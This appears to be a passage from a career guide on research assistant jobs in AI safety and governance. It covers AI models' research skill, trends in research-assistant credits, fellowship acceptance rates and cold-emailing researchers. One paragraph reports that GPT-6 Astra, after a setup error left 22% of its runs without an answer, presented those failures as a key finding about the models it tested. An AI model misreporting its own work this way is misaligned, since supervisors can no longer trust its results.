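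An experiment on research taste supports him, though that was not its main purpose. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. It split each of eight open-ended machine-learning tasks between two roles. A "Researcher" described experiments in words, and a "Coder", always the model Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported back. Some Researchers were AI models, and the others were 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts were therefore working with an AI that did the job a machine-learning lab would normally give a research assistant.

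The models also did well in the senior role. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including their pay. On these tasks, a model was better than experts at deciding what to try next, which many assistants never get to do.

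Models did less well when Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave them its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

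In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarised an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that would worry any supervisor. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

But Epoch's standard may be too high for this comparison. A supervisor expects to correct a new assistant's drafts, and an assistant who met 82% of an experienced employee's standard would be doing well. In November, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate chart-making.

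The two sets of results are fairly consistent. Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks came with a quick, reliable score, whereas nobody can score a policy memo in ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks that could be chance. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest human runs began by measuring how much results varied by chance, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Governance research has vague questions and no scores, so it looks much more like Epoch's work than like Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks.

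TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, the part of research taste that assistants most want to learn. Jaffe and Sherburn found no invented methods in the 540 model submissions they classified, but the human experts invented none either, so this result doesn't distinguish the models from the experts. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a better test, in which models had to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains.

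It is hard to test anyone's judgement about which projects deserve attention. The task in Anthropic's TASTE benchmark is to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, and the benchmark's makers estimate that human researchers agree with its answers 77% of the time. Experienced people disagree often enough that a newcomer should be wary of treating one senior researcher's taste as the right answer.

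### Whether researchers are hiring fewer assistants

The best recent evidence comes from economics. In *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) studied the acknowledgements in 11,718 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organisation that circulates new economics papers. The share thanking a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 37% afterwards. Part of the fall may be a return to normal after high figures in 2021 and 2022, but the share still fell by 2 to 2.5 percentage points when compared with 2018 and 2019 alone.

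Acknowledgements of assistants fell most sharply in a small series on econometrics and methods. Authors thanked an assistant in between 29% and 52% of its papers each year from 2018 to 2025, but in only 2 of 28 in 2026. They disclosed using AI in 8 of those 28. The same authors thanked assistants in 39% of their other papers that year, so they had not stopped using human help. Elsewhere, the fall in acknowledgements was not concentrated where authors disclosed AI use.

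These figures rule out a collapse in published credits, but they are a poor guide to current hiring. Authors differ in whom they thank, and a paper from 2026 may rest on work that an assistant did in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks with little supervision. Wallsten's method may be more telling than his results. Under his direction, Claude read and coded the acknowledgements and drafted the text, and ChatGPT ran an independent replication. Not long ago, that work would have taken an assistant months.

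Other researchers use both human assistants and AI. Gross and colleagues thank a human research assistant in the note where they disclose using Claude for some early drafting. After trying to automate its staff's work, Epoch was still advertising research jobs in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### If routine work goes first, or judgement too

If models take over only the routine work, assistants will spend more time directing models and checking their output. That could be a better apprenticeship, with less formatting and more argument about whether a result is real. But it would be harder to enter, because someone who has never cleaned a dataset may not notice when a model has done it badly. Assistants might also lose the close corrections that Aird's interviewee valued, because a supervisor who gets a literature review from a model will give the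 corrections to the model.

AI tools that make research easier to produce also help people who take the alternative routes. A fellow with ten weeks can now attempt a project that used to need a small team, and an independent newcomer has something like their own research assistant. But a polished report is weaker evidence of ability when anyone can generate one. Employers may then rely more on work tests and on people who have seen how the applicant thinks, which would make a senior researcher's reference more valuable.

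If models also become better than people at choosing questions and judging results, every route that consists mainly of years of training becomes less attractive, a doctorate most of all. Someone who starts one in autumn 2027 will probably finish between 2031 and 2033. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' efficiency on their tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025, though the quality of the final results has doubled only about every 15 months. Nobody knows whether models will get better at choosing problems as quickly. A newcomer who expects this should give more weight to what they could achieve in a post this year than to how good a researcher it might make them in six years. That favours short fellowships and assistant jobs on urgent projects, as long as human assistants still offer senior researchers something that models can't.

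## How many posts exist and how people get them

Nobody keeps a count of research assistants in AI safety and governance. The available figures come from job advertisements, fellowship organisers and a few researchers' guesses, the best known of which dates from 2019.

### The thirty-to-one claim

MIRI and FHI were then receiving hundreds of applications a year for researcher jobs. Carey and McCaslin wrote that requests to join as a research assistant were roughly thirty times rarer, and that researchers were probably making a big mistake by not asking more often.

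When a reader asked where the number came from, Carey called it an order-of-magnitude estimate from his experience at several organisations. He had asked various top researchers whether he could assist them, and was generally the only person asking at the time. Another reader objected that researcher jobs had an application process, whereas people who wanted to be assistants had to think of asking. Carey then guessed that even when employers advertise both kinds of job, three to ten times as many people apply for the researcher jobs.

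Having few rivals is an advantage only if there are enough posts. In the table's hypothetical example, an institute gets 300 applications a year for three researcher jobs.

| Route | Applicants a year | Posts | Chance per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher job | 300 | Three a year | 1 in 100 |
| Asking to assist, at Carey's thirty-to-one | 10 | One a year | 1 in 10 |
| Asking to assist, at Carey's thirty-to-one | 10 | One every ten years | 1 in 100 |
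| Advertised assistant job, at ten-to-one | 30 | One a year | 1 in 30 |
| Advertised assistant job, at three-to-one | 100 | One a year | 1 in 100 |

At thirty-to-one, asking to assist gives better odds as long as the institute hires more than one assistant for every thirty researchers. Most institutes could do that, so Carey and McCaslin may well have been right about 2019. At three-to-one, the institute would need to hire more than one assistant for every three researchers, which is much less likely. Van der Merwe could name only nine other people who had assisted Ord, Bostrom or MacAskill, including personal assistants.

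### Why researchers do without an assistant

Carey thought about half of researchers could use an assistant, whether or not they were hiring one. He thought a major reason they don't advertise is that they don't expect to find anyone worth hiring, so they avoid the administrative work of looking. Some may also feel awkward about asking their bosses. A senior research scholar at FHI said he would have liked a competent assistant but had never tried to get one, because he expected finding, hiring and managing the person to take too much time and effort.

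Money is the other obstacle. A researcher at a small animal-advocacy institute said that he and his colleagues could occasionally use an assistant, but didn't have enough work for a full-time one. He asked why they wouldn't instead hire a full researcher who could also do some routine work. Another commenter looked up salaries at the charity evaluator GiveWell and guessed that an assistant costs about 60% as much as a senior researcher. Somebody also has to manage the assistant. Aird replied that an assistant can be easier to find and hire, because they work under a researcher whose judgement the employer already trusts.

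Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring suggests that doubts about finding the right person are reasonable even when there are many good candidates. It was recruiting research analysts, who had their own assignments, so its experience is only a rough guide to hiring assistants. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes a résumé screen, three paid remote work tests, an interview and a three-month paid trial in person.

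| Point in the process | People |
|---|---|
| Very strong résumés and apparent commitment to the mission | More than 100 |
| Best performers on the work tests | 58 |
| Invited to the trial | 17 |
| Took part in the trial | 12 |
| Hired | 5, one of them without a trial |

In most cases the hiring committee could not tell who would suit the job until about two months into the trial. The work was new to Open Philanthropy, so it had few finished examples to show people and no settled idea of what good work looked like. Muehlhauser concluded that Open Philanthropy was weak at assessing and using a strong pool of talent. He suspected that several of the people it turned away could have excelled there.

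The trial alone used three person-years of salary to produce four hires, and participants found it more stressful than Open Philanthropy had expected. A single researcher who wants help with a book can't run a trial on that scale. But they usually know what they want done and can judge a literature review, which gives them an advantage over Open Philanthropy in 2018.

### How BERI employs assistants for university labs

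The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a nonprofit that removes some of these obstacles for university researchers. It can hire an assistant and handle the contract and pay while the professor directs the work. It has recruited assistants for Bostrom and for Anders Sandberg, another FHI researcher. By April 2026 it was supporting more than 115 collaborations in 15 countries, though most of that support is not for assistant posts.

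One of BERI's older advertisements, *Research Assistant for AI Standards Development*, gives a good idea of the work. In late 2022, BERI's policy analyst Tony Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, were writing guidance for developers of general-purpose AI, to accompany official American and international risk-management standards. The assistants would search the technical literature, compare sections of the draft with existing standards and regulations, and look for gaps. BERI expected to hire two people part-time, one technical and one with a policy background, at $30 to $50 an hour, equivalent to about $62,000 to $104,000 a year at forty hours a week. It had funding for only about one year.

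Applicants who reached an interview also took a written test of one or two hours. The assistants would have three half-hour video calls a week, and BERI wanted people who could meet deadlines with little or no supervision, which might have disappointed newcomers hoping for close training.

In April 2026 BERI was looking for a part-time "executive research assistant" for Jaime Fernández Fisac's robotics safety lab at Princeton. The job was remote and started at ten hours a week for six months, at $35 to $50 an hour, or at most $500 a week. The assistant would support the lab's research operations, publications and outreach, and BERI described the ideal candidate as a "technically grounded admin". An extension depended on raising more money. BERI can handle the paperwork for a professor, but the professor still needs time to manage the assistant, and somebody has to fund the post.

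### Assistant posts in 2026

At least five research assistant posts in or near AI safety and governance were open during 2026: the Princeton post, one at Cambridge, one at the AI Security Institute, and two at think tanks in Washington. The AI Security Institute's six-month contract paid about twice the rate of Cambridge's assistant grade.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had the post closest to the traditional job. Its *Research Assistant / Research Associate, Technology and National Security Program* describes a three-year appointment supporting a fellow or senior fellow who studies AI risks and how to reduce them. CNAS wanted strong writers who could also do administrative work, and it particularly encouraged people with a demonstrated interest in AI's national security risks to apply. A post with the same title appeared in September 2026 on effective altruism's *Opportunities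 Board*, where it was the only assistant job among nine policy listings. The other post, at CSET, was for research on how people and machines work together, and only current master's students at Georgetown could apply.

Five is a minimum, because professors hire for their own labs and many assistant jobs go unadvertised. But it is a small number, and most of the five would not suit a typical newcomer. The AI Security Institute wanted experience of running experiments on people, Georgetown's post was closed to outside applicants, and the Princeton one did not pay enough to live on. GovAI, which older advice often mentions, had no assistant vacancy on the 80,000 Hours job board in late October, only two summer fellowships for 2027.

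In Washington, research analyst jobs seem at least as easy to find as research assistant jobs. CSET's *Research Analysts* advertises several at once, in frontier AI, military technology and cybersecurity. Analyst jobs also seem to pay better. A listing for analysts working on AI security, with a July 2026 deadline, offered $72,000 to $80,000, while the think tank CSIS offered $55,000 to $60,000 for a research assistant in aerospace security. The fields differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

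None of the five employers has published its number of applicants, so it is unclear whether Carey's ratio still holds. One applicant, Garg, wrote in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) that he had been applying for short-term research assistant jobs for a few years, sometimes successfully. For the past few months he had applied specifically in AI safety, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far".

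### Competition for fellowships

Fellowship organisers publish more figures. GovAI's fellowship programme receives nearly 20,000 applications and has more than 100 participants a year, according to its 2026 advertisement *DC Chief of Staff*. GovAI's *Hiring Associate* lists picking the top 30 candidates from 15,000 applications as one of the problems the job involves.

MATS is less selective. It accepted a third of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone, and 4.3% in summer 2025. An unsigned analysis of selection at MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, about 600 reached the last of three stages, and about 120 received offers.

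More than 2,000 people applied for the autumn 2025 cohort of Anthropic's fellowship and 32 took part, according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026). The table also includes Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, and SPAR, a part-time programme that people can do remotely alongside a job.

| Programme | Share admitted | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, per year | About 0.5% of applications | £14,000 in London or about $25,000 in Washington, for summer 2027 |
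| Anthropic, autumn 2025 | At most 1.6% | $3,850 a week in 2026 |
| Pivotal, 2026 | Typically about 3% | £6,000 to £8,000 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | About 5.5% | $19,200 and free housing, for summer 2027 |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | 20% of people who applied to three to five projects | None |

*Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) gives the Pivotal figures, and *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) gives Anthropic's stipend. Anthropic pays about three and a half times what the aerospace assistant at CSIS earns in a week, but its fellowship lasts only four months.

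A serious candidate has better odds than these percentages suggest. GovAI counts applications, and one person may send several. Many people also start an application and never finish it. In summer 2025, MATS admitted about 7% of those who completed every stage, and in 2026 about one in five of those who reached the last stage got an offer.

Fellowships have also grown. Anthropic planned its first cohort for 10 to 15 people and now counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025, over 35% of whom went on to work there full-time. GovAI, MATS and Anthropic together probably take around 300 people a year. Even if there are ten times as many assistant openings as the five advertised, a newcomer will find far more fellowship places. However, fellowships last a few months, while the assistant post at CNAS lasts three years.

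Applying takes time too. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) records one applicant's season of applications. His unsuccessful MATS application took 22 hours, including 13 on forms for particular research groups and three on a work test.

A rejection of this kind is weak evidence about the applicant. In MATS's analysis of three recent cohorts, application information explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A timed coding test helped predict who got in, but not how mentors rated them. This is partly because MATS only has ratings for the people it admitted, who were all strong applicants, so the analysis can't show how the others would have done. References from people at AI safety organisations helped applicants more than any other kind, and a year as an assistant is one way to earn such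 a reference.

The MATS numbers also help to explain the shortage of assistant jobs. MATS's *Summer 2025* records 115 prospective mentors applying for a cohort with 57 mentors, and MATS accepted only 27% of mentor applicants for the following winter. Some of those rejected may have been poor supervisors, but all the applicants were willing to take on a newcomer if a programme would recruit, pay and help manage that person. This suggests that cost and administration deter senior researchers from hiring assistants more than a dislike of supervising does.

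### Writing to a researcher unasked

Researchers often don't advertise assistant posts, so several advisers recommend writing to them directly. Carey got his post at MIRI by asking whether it could use an assistant. In the discussion of his *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team* (2022), Anderljung told an undergraduate that the best way to get a post might start with reading the researcher's work.

The advocate of university lab jobs gives the only detailed figures. They wrote to 12 people at their own mid-tier American university, spoke to three and got one offer, which was clearly exploitative. They then listed 100 people at a top university in the same city and wrote to about 70, of whom 40 replied, 20 wanted an interview and three made immediate offers. That is roughly one offer for every 23 emails, close to the rate at MATS, and an email takes much less work than a MATS application.

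The economics assistant disagrees. In their experience, employers usually advertise full-time posts. People who aren't students very rarely get work by emailing professors, because most professors lack either a continuing need for another assistant or the money to pay one. Students do better because universities often set aside money for training them and expect professors to help.

Field probably explains more of the difference than student status does. The lab advocate was a student at the time, but their good offers came from a university where they weren't enrolled. They had worked in physics and biology, where labs need many assistants and have grants to pay them, and they warned that a few weeks of Python would count for less in computer science. Economics has job boards and formal pre-doc programmes, so a professor there who wants an assistant already has plenty of applicants. Funding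 underlies both explanations, so a newcomer can save time by checking whether a researcher has any before writing to them.

AI safety falls somewhere between the two. Its nonprofits are small and informal, which favours a direct approach, but they now have thousands of fellowship applicants to choose from. People who got jobs this way are also more likely to post about it than those who wrote 70 emails and heard nothing.

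Carey said that a strong candidate who wrote to him might get a job or prompt him to open a hiring round, but that such candidates were often people he had met at a conference, people who had got far in an internship application, or people somebody had referred. Similarly, of the 58 people who did best on Open Philanthropy's work tests, 90% had heard of the job through several sources in its existing networks, and none came from its messages to strangers. Three of the five people Open Philanthropy hired might not have applied without personal encouragement.

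A failed fellowship application can therefore lead to an assistant job. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) describes "near misses", people who would have been a good fit if there had been room. At first, every SPAR project rejected the applicant who spent 22 hours on MATS. Two mentors who had interviewed him then wrote to ask whether he had got in. They were surprised that he hadn't, because of an apparent misunderstanding about how selection worked, and he ended up with a place. Someone rejected after a final interview could reasonably ask whether the mentor needs an assistant.

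Looking beyond famous names also helps. In autumn 2025, the most popular project at SPAR received 249 applications and the least popular received five. The lab advocate recommends early- and mid-career professors because full professors tend to need help less urgently.

The email can be short. In the advocate's version, the writer gives their background, names the particular projects that interest them and asks for a conversation that week. The advocate advises against sending identical messages, because professors in a department talk to each other, and suggests having a CV ready in order to reply quickly.

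An email to a researcher who doubts that an assistant would be worth the trouble should also offer something easy to judge. A two-page review of the evidence on a question from the researcher's latest paper would show more than a paragraph about enthusiasm. The writer can then propose one small paid task with a deadline, and mention any grant or organisation that could cover the pay. It is much easier for the researcher to decide whether to spend an hour or two looking at a piece of work than whether to hire someone for a year.
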